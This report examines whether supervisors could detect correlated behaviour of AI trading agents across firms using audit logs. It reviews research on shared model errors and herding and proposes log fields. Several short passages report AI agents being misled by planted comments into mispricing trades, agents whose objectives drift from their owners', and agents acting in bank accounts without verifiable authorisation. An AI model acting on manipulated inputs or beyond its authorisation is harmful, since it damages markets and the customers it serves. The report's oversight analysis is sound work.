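# Detecting correlated behaviour of AI agents across firms from audit logs

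## Shared models, audit logs and systemic risk: the background

AI agents at different firms behave in a correlated way when they act alike at the same time more often than they would if they decided independently. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions, such as placing orders, with little or no human approval. A firm that runs one can keep an audit log, a time-stamped record of the agent's inputs, model calls, tool use, actions and approvals that others can check later. Many firms' agents depend on models from a few companies. Supervisors (the public authorities that oversee firms or markets, such as central banks and securities regulators) have begun to worry that these agents could all react to an event in the same way. It is an open question whether audit logs would let a supervisor detect this. Most of the evidence comes from finance.

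### The forty managers

Suppose forty asset managers each run a trading agent for a bond fund. Twenty-eight of the agents use a model from one provider, and the remaining twelve use models from three others. At 14:00 a central bank publishes a statement on interest rates. By 14:06 thirty-three of the agents have each sold about €60 million of ten-year government bonds, nearly €2 billion in total. Dealers would normally absorb perhaps €500 million in those six minutes, so the price drops sharply.

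Each agent depends on a chain of suppliers. The model provider trains the language model and supplies it, usually over the internet. A cloud platform, which rents out computing power, runs the model. A software vendor turns the model into a trading product by writing the agent's standing instructions and connecting it to news, prices and an order system. The deploying firm, here the asset manager, buys the product, sets the fund's limits and answers to a supervisor for what the agent does. Two managers who bought from rival vendors may therefore depend on the same model without knowing it. They may also have different versions, or fixed states, of a model under one product name, because a provider can replace one version with another without changing the name.

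A financial supervisor's authority mostly covers firms that deploy AI. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that the main AI developers fall outside that authority. They wrote for the Advisory Scientific Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole.

Suppose that a compliance officer at one of the managers opens the log the next morning. At 14:00:04 the statement arrived from the news feed. At 14:00:09 the agent sent it to the model, together with the fund's holdings. The model answered that rates would probably stay high for longer and that long bonds looked expensive. The agent checked the proposed sale against the fund's limits, which allow sales of up to €100 million without a person's approval, and placed the order at 14:01:10. The officer has nothing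 to object to, because the input was genuine, any bond trader would recognise the reasoning, and the sale stayed within its limit. Thirty-two other firms have logs with much the same entries, but no firm can tell this from its own log.

Other parties hold different parts of the record. The trading venue has the orders but no reason to know which model was behind them. The model provider may notice a burst of similar requests without learning which ones led to trades.

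Once the price fall does damage of its own, the sales create systemic risk, the risk that many firms fail or react together and impair a whole market or service. The lower price is a new input to all forty agents and may set off more selling. Funds that borrowed against the same bonds have to find cash. Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk in finance to five sources: liquidity mismatch (short-term debts that fund assets which are hard to sell quickly), common exposure, interconnectedness, the lack of substitutes for a critical service, and leverage (heavy borrowing). The main source for the forty managers is common exposure, which the advisers compare to a biological system without diversity, where one change in climate can make the whole system collapse. The managers hold the same bonds and may also interpret the statement in the same way. Traditional stress tests are poorly suited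 to detecting a shared interpretation. They use tables of what banks owe one another, which the advisers note do not capture well the simultaneous failure of firms that rely on one model.

### Why the agents might have sold together

Whether thirty-three sales out of forty are too many for coincidence depends on how likely each agent was to sell after this particular statement. If an agent of this kind sells after three in ten central bank statements, and the forty decided independently, about twelve would sell on a typical occasion, with a standard deviation of just under three. Thirty-three sales would then be practically impossible. But the three-in-ten average includes both dull and startling statements. If this one was such bad news for bonds that any competent agent had an 80 per cent chance of selling, independent decisions would produce about thirty-two sales, and thirty-three would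 be unremarkable.

In that case the explanation is a common signal, meaning an outside event or data item that many agents receive, such as a news report or a price fall. A different model would not have helped, and forty human managers might have done the same. The market may still be fragile, and a supervisor may still want to know that so many funds would sell at the same time.

The model version could instead explain the sales. Of the twenty-eight agents on the dominant provider's model, twenty-six sold. Perhaps that version interprets an ambiguous phrase in the statement as a promise to raise rates, while most human readers would not. Every firm running it would then be exposed to the same mistake at the same time. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a flaw of this kind in a widely used model could make many institutions fail together. But agents running the same version may still act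 differently. Language models are probabilistic, as the same advisers stress, and can give different answers to the same query at different times. The managers' instructions, holdings and limits also differ.

Seven of the agents on the three smaller providers' models also sold. Their logs carry other model names, so a supervisor who sorted the forty agents by model version would count them as independent of the twenty-six, but they may not be. Companies that train models on much the same text may end up with models that have the same disposition, for instance to treat any hint of inflation as a reason to sell long bonds. Such a shared assumption would not appear in any log field. The advisers remark that people in finance share assumptions too, because everyone learns the same theory from the same textbooks. Researchers have to determine by experiment how alike separate models are.

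Writers on the subject often group these explanations together. In a set of slides, Leonardo Gambacorta, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes "model, data and algorithmic herding" as the product of a concentrated supply chain. Cecchetti and colleagues put reliance on one model and reliance on one data source under a single heading, model uniformity. That is enough for a general warning, but a supervisor who has to act on the logs needs to separate the explanations because the remedies differ. Spreading firms across more providers would weaken the effect of one faulty version but do little about an assumption that all the providers' models share. More than one explanation can also apply at once. The statement may have given every agent some reason to sell, while a quirk of the model made the response more uniform than the news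 warranted.

An outage can also make agents behave alike, but without any of them making a decision. If the cloud platform fails at 14:00 and thirty agents stop trading at once, the loss of buyers can badly harm a market. From market data alone, it can be hard to tell whether an agent stayed out on the model's advice or could not reach the model, since neither case produces orders. The logs quickly distinguish the two, because the first case leaves a completed model call and the second leaves an error message or a gap.

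Outages also have precedents. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows devices, each of which had to be repaired by hand. Cecchetti and colleagues class the episode under lack of substitutes. Authorities have begun to prepare for this kind of failure. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England calls on firms and authorities to revisit whether key technology providers are resilient enough. It also stresses the need to put into operation the UK's regime for critical third parties, the suppliers on which much of the financial sector depends. There is no equivalent regime for the case where agents keep working but all sell at once.

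### Who has raised the question

In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, set out hypothetical scenarios for AI in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations. Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025) quotes his warning that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk". Economists use "herding" to describe traders moving together, whether by imitation or because they think alike.

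In December 2025, the European advisers asked which features of AI worsen systemic risk. They listed eleven existing features, including speed, opacity, excessive trust and the concentration of providers, and checked each against their five sources of risk. They ranked monitoring difficulties first. Developers may lack an accurate overview of their own systems, users may be unable to tell whether an agent is doing what they intended, and authorities may be unable to tell whether it complies with the rules. Concentration and model uniformity came next. The executive summary calls this an order of importance, but in the body of the report the ranking reflects only how many sources of risk each feature affects. Monitoring difficulties affect all five, while concentration and uniformity affect four each. Cecchetti and colleagues state that the table does not show how intense any of the risks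 is, so a feature that affects two sources could be more dangerous than one that affects four. The ranking does support the claim that poor visibility makes every other problem on the list harder to manage.

Risk managers already follow the same best practice, and the top four suppliers of financial risk software hold more than half of their market, so the advisers are not surprised that firms' risk assessments respond to shocks in similar ways. They claim only that AI may make this worse. The question was still open in May 2026, when Robin Lumsdaine, who co-wrote the report, opened a panel at a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference. The Atlanta Fed's summary of the session, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), lists among its critical questions whether common AI models could drive new forms of herding.

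Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has come closest to describing the problem this report addresses. In *Agents of change*, a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) argued that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a stressed market, and more so if their objectives have drifted from the ones their owners set. She concluded that authorities must now ask whether the system can "observe and contain" the resulting behaviour, as well as whether each firm can use its models well. Audit logs might help with observing it. To contain it, she suggested possible market-wide guardrails similar to circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move. The Bank is also experimenting with simulations, together with the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank, to learn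 which features of an agent's design could drive herding. Breeden did not propose collecting firms' logs, but she said that having a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. If she is right, it becomes more important to have a record that someone can examine afterwards.

Barr returned to the subject in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech prepared for delivery in Milan on 16 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026) reports him as saying that traders who use a small group of models with overlapping training data could respond to new information in similar ways. A flaw common to several systems, or manipulated inputs, could then disrupt markets more broadly. His wording covers both a shared model version and a shared assumption, since models from different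 providers can have training data in common.

Barr spoke days after the Fed published a survey in which 87 per cent of its contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), the contacts were concerned about cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies, and a slowdown in AI earnings that might drag down share prices. Herd-like trading was among the concerns that Barr added himself, so the survey figure does not measure concern about it.

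### How far trading agents are in use

Few firms yet let an agent trade as the forty managers do. In June 2026, Breeden cited a practitioners' review from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, and said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly. In his later speech, in November, Barr also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes. European asset managers mainly use AI to support investment decisions made by people, according to data from the EU's securities regulator cited by Cecchetti and colleagues. The few funds that advertise their use of AI have performed neither better nor worse than their peers.

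General surveys of AI adoption are a poor guide to the use of AI agents. Half of the insurers that answered a 2024 survey by the EU's insurance regulator used AI in their non-life business, but a model that helps price car policies is very different from an agent that places orders.

Agents may reach bank deposits sooner than bond funds. Barr warned that customers' agents might detect a better interest rate or a sign of strain at a bank and move money automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond to a run. He said major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports less concern among the experts consulted, who thought technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made it unlikely that agents would move consumers' deposits on a large scale soon.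 The deposit case would also be harder to reconstruct from logs, because the agents would belong to the customers and the bank's records might show only the withdrawals.

Supervisors are already asking banks about AI agents, although their use is not yet common. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators, including the Fed, have been questioning banks about their use of advanced models. One of the questions is whether a bank can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank can answer that truthfully about its own agents without knowing how its competitors' agents would behave at the same time.

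## Whether agents built on the same or similar models act alike

Experiments suggest that AI agents at different firms do behave in correlated ways. Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and the overlap is greater among more accurate models. When seven models responded to identical trading scenarios, their decisions were more correlated than the main price signal explained. But agents built on the same model can still act differently when a situation has more than one defensible answer. Almost all the evidence comes from tests and simulations rather than live markets.

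Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that this can make society worse off even when the shared algorithm is better than the alternatives, because everyone who uses it makes the same errors. Each firm still has good reason to choose the best model, since it gains the accuracy and bears little of the harm from lost variety.

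### Models from different companies share mistakes

Two good models often agree because both are right, so researchers look at how often they agree when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, wrong answers from 349 models matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

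Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and people might choose the same ones. The pattern across models is more informative. Having the same developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 points on HELM. Even after allowing for that, accurate models had more of their errors in common than inaccurate ones. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

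Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy. They calculate how often two models agree, using the probability that each assigns to every answer, and compare this with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

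A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its band, so that successive versions of one company's model could not account for the result. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind that agents use.

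Newer models have not become much more varied. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models from 20 providers and found that their answers to open-ended questions differed only modestly in meaning. They also estimated how similarly two models produce text by measuring how well their responses compress together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that were less similar by this measure chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often. When they used the measure to pick varied groups of five models, majority votes gave 11.4 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

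Mixing model families may also do less than the fall in correlation suggests. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models with simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepted 10 per cent of false claims, both would accept 4.2 per cent at the higher correlation and 3.3 per cent at the lower, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. The actual rate of shared errors was 9.8 per cent of false claims for same-family pairs and only a little lower, 8.9 per cent, for different-family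 pairs. With a second type of classifier, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent. Whether a pair came from one family affected shared errors less than how often each model erred.

Forecasting is closer to what a trading agent does than answering multiple-choice exam questions is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the figures are not directly comparable. An outcome that surprises everyone also makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, whether or not they reason alike.

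### Seven models in 64 trading scenarios

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of trading behaviour. The researchers gave seven models the same 64 invented scenarios, which varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

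If an asset is worth $120 and trades at $100, any sensible trader buys. To remove this reaction, Ross and colleagues estimated how strongly each model responded to the price gap and subtracted that response from its trades. They then correlated what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models. This is a form of residual correlation, the correlation between agents' actions after removing their response to known facts.

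Pairs of more capable models had higher residual correlations, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.001), or by ratings from people who compare chatbots' answers (p = 0.001). Sharing a provider did not significantly predict the correlation in either case (p = 0.28 and 0.39). Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies would not address the main cause of the correlation.

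A simple calculation shows why correlation matters so much in a large group. Suppose that N agents each have actions with variance s², and that any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average action is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to r·s², divided by N²:

[N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, because their individual differences cancel out. The second term does not contain N, so it sets a floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues put the variance of a single model at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which implies an r of just under 0.5. For forty agents like the bond managers', the formula gives a variance of about 0.0103, compared with about 0.0005 for forty independent agents. The effective number of decision-makers, meaning the number of independent agents whose average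 would vary as much, is therefore about two.

Agents that all run the same model can have an even smaller effective number. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 among such agents and attributes it to training on human preferences, in which developers tune a model towards answers that people like. With that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which summarises related findings, gives the same figure for ten forecasters trained this way.

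The formula is sound, but the numbers Ross and colleagues put into it are less reliable. Their 21 pairs are not independent, since each model appears in six of them and one unusual model could shift all six. Their p-values are therefore probably too small. Tieman and Markou had the same problem with 703 pairs and dealt with it by resampling whole models instead of pairs.

The finding on providers is even weaker. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four providers. Any seven of them include only three pairs from the same provider, far too few to rule out a moderate effect of sharing a provider. Kim and colleagues studied hundreds of models and did find such an effect on their leaderboards. It is safer to conclude that models from different providers can be strongly correlated than that the provider makes no difference.

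The correlation may also include reactions that human traders would share. The regression removed only the response to the price gap, although the scenarios also varied trends, volatility and analysts' views. If two models both buy when prices are rising, their trades count as correlated, as would the trades of two people with the same habit. Ross and colleagues did not run the scenarios with human traders. A supervisor with detailed logs could remove more of these shared reactions and might find a lower correlation. The link between capability and correlation could be partly due to consistency, because a weak model that answers erratically will correlate poorly with any other model.

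### When agreement steadies a market and when it distorts one

Correlated trades are not necessarily harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in a single asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Each run combined agents built on one model with noise traders, simulated participants who buy and sell at random. The price rose or fell with the balance of buy and sell orders.

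As agents replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. In markets with only agents, the average pricing error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The errors differed because some models traded more forcefully against a wrong price than others. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, was the most cautious. The agents had accurate information and interpreted it the same way, so their agreement corrected the price.

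The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all saying that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that the agents should trade on a lower figure. The pricing error now grew with the agents' share of the market. In a market with no noise traders, it was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards the true value 42 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Haiku and 68 per cent for Gemini. With neutral comments, all three models' orders had done so every time.

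The experiment used the kind of manipulated inputs that Barr warned about, but it does not show that a mixed group of models would be equally vulnerable. In each simulated market, all the agents ran on the same model and read the same comments, so the experiment measures the damage from a misleading common signal more than the effect of a shared model. People might also have followed such unanimous advice. The market was very simple, with one asset whose true value trading could not affect, and each condition was run only three to five times.

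The favourable result also relies on a comparison with noise traders, which is a low standard. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that language-model traders were worse than humans at reaching the competitive price in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post prices. Their behaviour also differed substantially between model families, so models that make similar mistakes on exams do not necessarily trade alike.

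### Agents that ignore the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, found that language models were less inclined than finance professionals to follow other traders. They gave the models an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 professionals in London. Participants trade an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who ignores the signal and copies the majority is herding.

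Hansen and Lee used four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Across the two main versions of the experiment, their agents followed the private signal in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The agents disregarded the signal in at most 9 per cent of decisions, while the professionals did so in about 20 per cent. When the agents disregarded the signal and traded, they went against the crowd.

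The agents acted independently partly because most of them mistakenly ignored the information that earlier trades contain about other people's signals. After a run of sales had pushed the price down to about 15, one agent with a bad signal still bought, reasoning that a 30 per cent chance of 100 was worth 30. Once the agents were told explicitly when herding was the best choice, they herded in 47 per cent of decisions in the version where they had previously never herded. A general instruction to act as a professional who maximises profits for the firm changed little. A vendor could therefore make agents herd by writing a trading rule into their instructions, even if the model does not herd by default.

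Agents that herd less can still behave alike. In one round, all the agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to trade on a bad signal at a price of 30, because they thought the asset was worth exactly that. This did not count as herding because they acted identically without copying anyone. The experiment gives each trader a separate signal, whereas the forty bond managers' agents all read the same central bank statement. Agents that reliably follow their information, as these did, will tend to make the same trades when given the same information. Hansen and Lee say they leave model monoculture aside.

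One of their variations shows how a flaw in a single model version could affect many firms. They changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded in the wrong direction every time, while its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, behaved much as it had with the original colours. Firms running the older version would all have made the error together, and updating to the newer one would have removed it.

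Agents on the same model can also disagree. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 30 simulated investors decided whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Each investor was a separate copy of DeepSeek's R1 model with the same instructions, and the randomness setting was zero. In this experiment, though, all 30 withdrew when the fund's prospects were poor and all 30 stayed when they were good.

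In between, staying paid off only if enough others stayed, and the investors split. In their written reasoning, those that stayed expected everyone to do so because it was best for the group. Those that withdrew either assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or go, or prepared for the worst. The instructions gave the model no reason to prefer one way of predicting the others, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change which one it used.

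The disagreement disappeared when each investor received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's prospects. All 30 reasoned that the others would withdraw if their estimates fell below some cut-off, and followed that rule themselves. In one example, 14 stayed and 16 withdrew, but only because their estimates lay on different sides of the cut-off. A supervisor who looked only at the withdrawals could miss that every investor was using the same rule. Bad news that pushed all the estimates below the cut-off would make all 30 investors withdraw at once.

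How alike agents act also depends on their design. Anand and colleagues ran the same game with Q-learning, an older trial-and-error learning method that trading firms already use. The Q-learning agents coordinated more tightly than the language models. When the fund could default, they withdrew too often, because a few bad outcomes led them to withdraw even when staying was the better choice. Language models could therefore make some markets less uniform if they replaced such programs.

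Agents may also act alike because they benefit from matching each other. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes this from the similarity that models have by default. A run on a fund involves both, since a saver who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw too.

Researchers have not yet established how these tendencies combine in a real market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live agent trading, and none that recorded coordination across firms in a live market. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) begins to fill part of this gap with a six-month record of two fleets of agents, including an analysis of their herding, but two fleets are too few to show how agents behave across competing firms.

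### Job applicants whom every employer rejects

Hiring is a comparable case outside finance. An applicant rejected by one employer may still be accepted by another, but this is less likely if both use the same screening model. Researchers use the term "systemic exclusion" for cases where every employer an applicant tries rejects them.

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the employers used one model with one ranking, 75 per cent would get none, since the same quarter would get every interview. Using a mix of models therefore prevents most of the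 exclusion, but leaves far more than independent choices would. Some of the remaining exclusion may be justified, because a few applicants may suit none of the jobs.

The harm also depends on how the market works. In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person and applicants chose among their offers. Applicants who found work were more likely to get an employer they liked when all employers used a single model, because the applicants it favoured had several offers. Employers did worst with a single model picked at random. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies because those models were more accurate, even though they were also more alike than a random selection.

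The study used real résumés but not real employers or hiring decisions, so it does not measure how many people similar models have kept out of work. New York City already requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms. Kim and colleagues note that little research has examined what happens when several employers use the same algorithm.

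## What an agent's log must record, and what firms keep today

A supervisor comparing agents across firms needs logs that show which model version each agent used, what instructions and data the model received, and what the agent tried to do. Few banks keep such records for generative AI, and in a 2026 study about a third kept no logs. The logging duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet, and they will not cover trading agents unless the EU changes the Act's list of high-risk uses.

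To explain thirty-three sales, a supervisor needs the same fields in the same format from every firm, whereas the compliance officer who checked one manager's log needed only enough detail to see whether a sale broke the firm's rules.

### A specification with one complete record

A firm should write one record each time an event prompts its agent to make a decision, even if the agent then does nothing. Suppose thirty-three of forty agents sold and firms logged only trades. A supervisor would see the thirty-three sales but couldn't tell whether the other seven agents had considered selling or were switched off.

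The software around an agent's model can write these records automatically, because the agent's inputs and actions pass through it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. It can also include checkpoints where a person must approve an action. The scaffold gives the model access to tools and other services. In the bond managers' case, the vendor supplies both the harness and the scaffold.

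A supervisor could require the following fields. The entries are for one of the managers that sold.

| Field | Question it answers | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Firm and agent | Whose decision was it? | Manager 17, bond agent 2, record 4,031 |
| Synchronised time | How soon after the event did the agent act, and who acted first? | Statement received 14:00:04.112; sent to model 14:00:09.087; answer received 14:00:41.530; order placed 14:01:10.206 |
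| Model version and settings | Did agents use the same model in the same state? | Requested: Model A, latest. Answered: Model A, version of 14 September 2026. Randomness setting 0.2. Provider's request number 7c41e9 |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Did agents have the same instructions? | Vendor's template: fingerprint 9f3a27. Manager's additions: fingerprint 51d0b8 |
| Retrieved documents | What did the model read? | Central bank statement: fingerprint b27e40. Fund's investment policy: fingerprint 08c4f1 |
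| Data feed | Where did the information come from? | News feed N, item 48213; price feed P |
| Tool calls | Which other services shaped the decision, and did they work? | Holdings lookup, bond valuation and limit check, all successful |
| Action and outcome | What did the agent try to do, and what happened? | Tried to sell €60 million of ten-year government bonds; sold all by 14:03:52 |
| Human approval | Could a person have stopped it? | No reviewer; sales up to €100 million need no approval |
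| Software vendor and cloud platform | Who built the agent, and where did the model run? | Vendor V, trading product 4.2; cloud platform C |

The model field needs two entries, the name the firm requested and the version that responded, because the name does not always identify a version. Only the version that responded is useful for comparison.

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text by a mathematical function. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to reconstruct a long text from its fingerprint. Two managers can therefore compare fingerprints to find out whether their agents have the same instructions, without showing each other the instructions. The central bank's statement is public, so a supervisor can compute its fingerprint and search every log for it. Short or predictable texts are less safe, because an outsider can compute the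 fingerprints of likely texts and look for a match.

Fingerprints match only when texts are identical. Changing the fund's name in an agent's instructions changes the entire fingerprint. The sample record therefore has separate fingerprints for the vendor's template and the manager's additions. News services may also reformat a statement, so the record includes the feed's item number.

### What a supervisor would miss without each field

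If the manager's clock were two minutes slow, its log would record the order at 13:59:10, before the central bank published its statement. With forty unreliable clocks, a supervisor could not tell which agents reacted to the statement and which reacted to earlier sales. EU market rules already require members of trading venues to keep their clocks within a millisecond of official time for most electronic trading.

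The model version can explain why some agents acted differently, as well as why others acted alike. Of the 28 agents on the dominant provider's model, two did not sell. Suppose they were the only two still on the previous version. If the logs recorded the version and not just the product name, the supervisor could see that all 26 agents on the new version sold and neither agent on the old one did. Two agents prove very little, but the supervisor would know which versions to compare in a replay test, which feeds the same inputs to several models. The test also needs the original settings, since a model may answer differently with more randomness or more time to reason.

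Without the system prompt and the vendor's name, a supervisor could attribute behaviour to the models that actually came from the vendor's instructions. Seven agents on the smaller providers' models also sold. Suppose five of them came from the same vendor as most of the twenty-six, and that the vendor's template tells every agent to sell long bonds at any hint of higher rates. The supervisor would see agents on different companies' models making the same trade and might suspect that the models shared an assumption from their training. Hansen and Lee's experiments give a reason to check the prompt first, since changing the instructions was enough to make their agents herd.

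A faulty input can also look like a faulty model. If a news feed dropped the word "not" from the central bank's statement, every agent that read that feed would misunderstand the statement in the same way. The feed's item number and the document's fingerprint would reveal the problem. If a valuation service used by many managers returned the wrong price, only the logged tool calls would show it.

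The log's record of tool calls should include calls to other models. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an agent can recruit other AIs as assistants. An agent on a small provider's model might send the central bank's statement to the dominant provider's model for a summary. If the log named only the agent's main model, the supervisor would count the agent as independent of the twenty-six, even though it had relied on the same interpretation.

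Orders that never reached the market matter because they show what other agents would have done, which market data does not record. If five of the seven agents that did not sell had tried to, but their firms' limits blocked the orders, then thirty-eight agents made the same decision. Looser limits would have added about €300 million to the sales.

The approval field shows whether a person had a real chance to break the pattern. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. A firm needs to record who reviewed the action, what authority that person had, what triggered the review and where the person could escalate it. The time each review took is also useful for comparing firms. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will start to rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions.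 If ten reviewers each approved a €60 million sale within three seconds, a supervisor should probably treat the sales as the agents' decisions.

### Four places where records arise

The deploying firm can keep every field, but it is also the firm being monitored. Three other parties hold records that could confirm or correct its log.

| Source | Completeness | Independence from the deploying firm | Retention |
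|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying firm | Can hold every field | None | The firm's own policy, unless a law sets a minimum |
| Model provider | Prompts, answers and exact version, but not the resulting orders | A separate company, but with an interest in the result if its model is at fault | Often a matter of weeks; some contracts forbid storing prompts |
| Cloud platform | Server activity and outages, but usually no readable prompts | A separate company, although customers control many of the logs | Largely the customer's choice |
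| Trading venue | Orders, cancellations and trades, but no models and no decisions to do nothing | High | At least five years for order data in the EU |

Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of the risks. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the user, who knows the purpose, may never hear of those weaknesses. The records are divided in a similar way, so neither the provider nor the venue can connect a model's answer to an order.

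The firm's log can link a model request to an order if it contains the provider's request number and the venue's order number. A supervisor could then pick a few dozen records, ask the provider which version answered each request, and ask the venue whether each order matches the firm's record. This would take much less work than collecting all four sets of records, and firms would not know in advance which entries the supervisor would check.

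Venue records also have gaps. Investors trade many government bonds directly with dealers, so a venue's records may cover only some of the sales. When a venue's member makes the investment decision itself, EU order records include a code for the person or algorithm responsible. But each firm chooses its own codes, and they don't identify the model.

Retention is a bigger problem for cross-firm comparison than for an ordinary investigation. To judge whether thirty-three sales were unusual, a supervisor must know how often these agents sell after central bank statements. The European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve each normally hold eight scheduled interest rate meetings a year, so six months of logs would cover about four statements from either one. Forty agents would make 160 decisions after those four statements, but the decisions after any one statement all respond to the same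 news, so they provide little evidence of how agents react to statements in general. Several years of records would be much more useful, although many of the agents would have changed models by then.

### What banks keep

The best evidence on current practice comes from a study of banks by Risk.net, a trade publication. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports that only one respondent, a specialist European lender, records and reviews all prompts and outputs of the generative models it uses. Roughly half the banks keep logs but use them mainly for audits or for investigations after something has gone wrong. They include three global systemically important banks, whose failure would most endanger the financial system.

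Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking 2026* covered 44 banks. If all of them answered the question about logs, a third would be about fifteen banks, and each bank would account for more than two percentage points. The shares are therefore rough, but a change of a few points would not alter the finding that complete records are rare.

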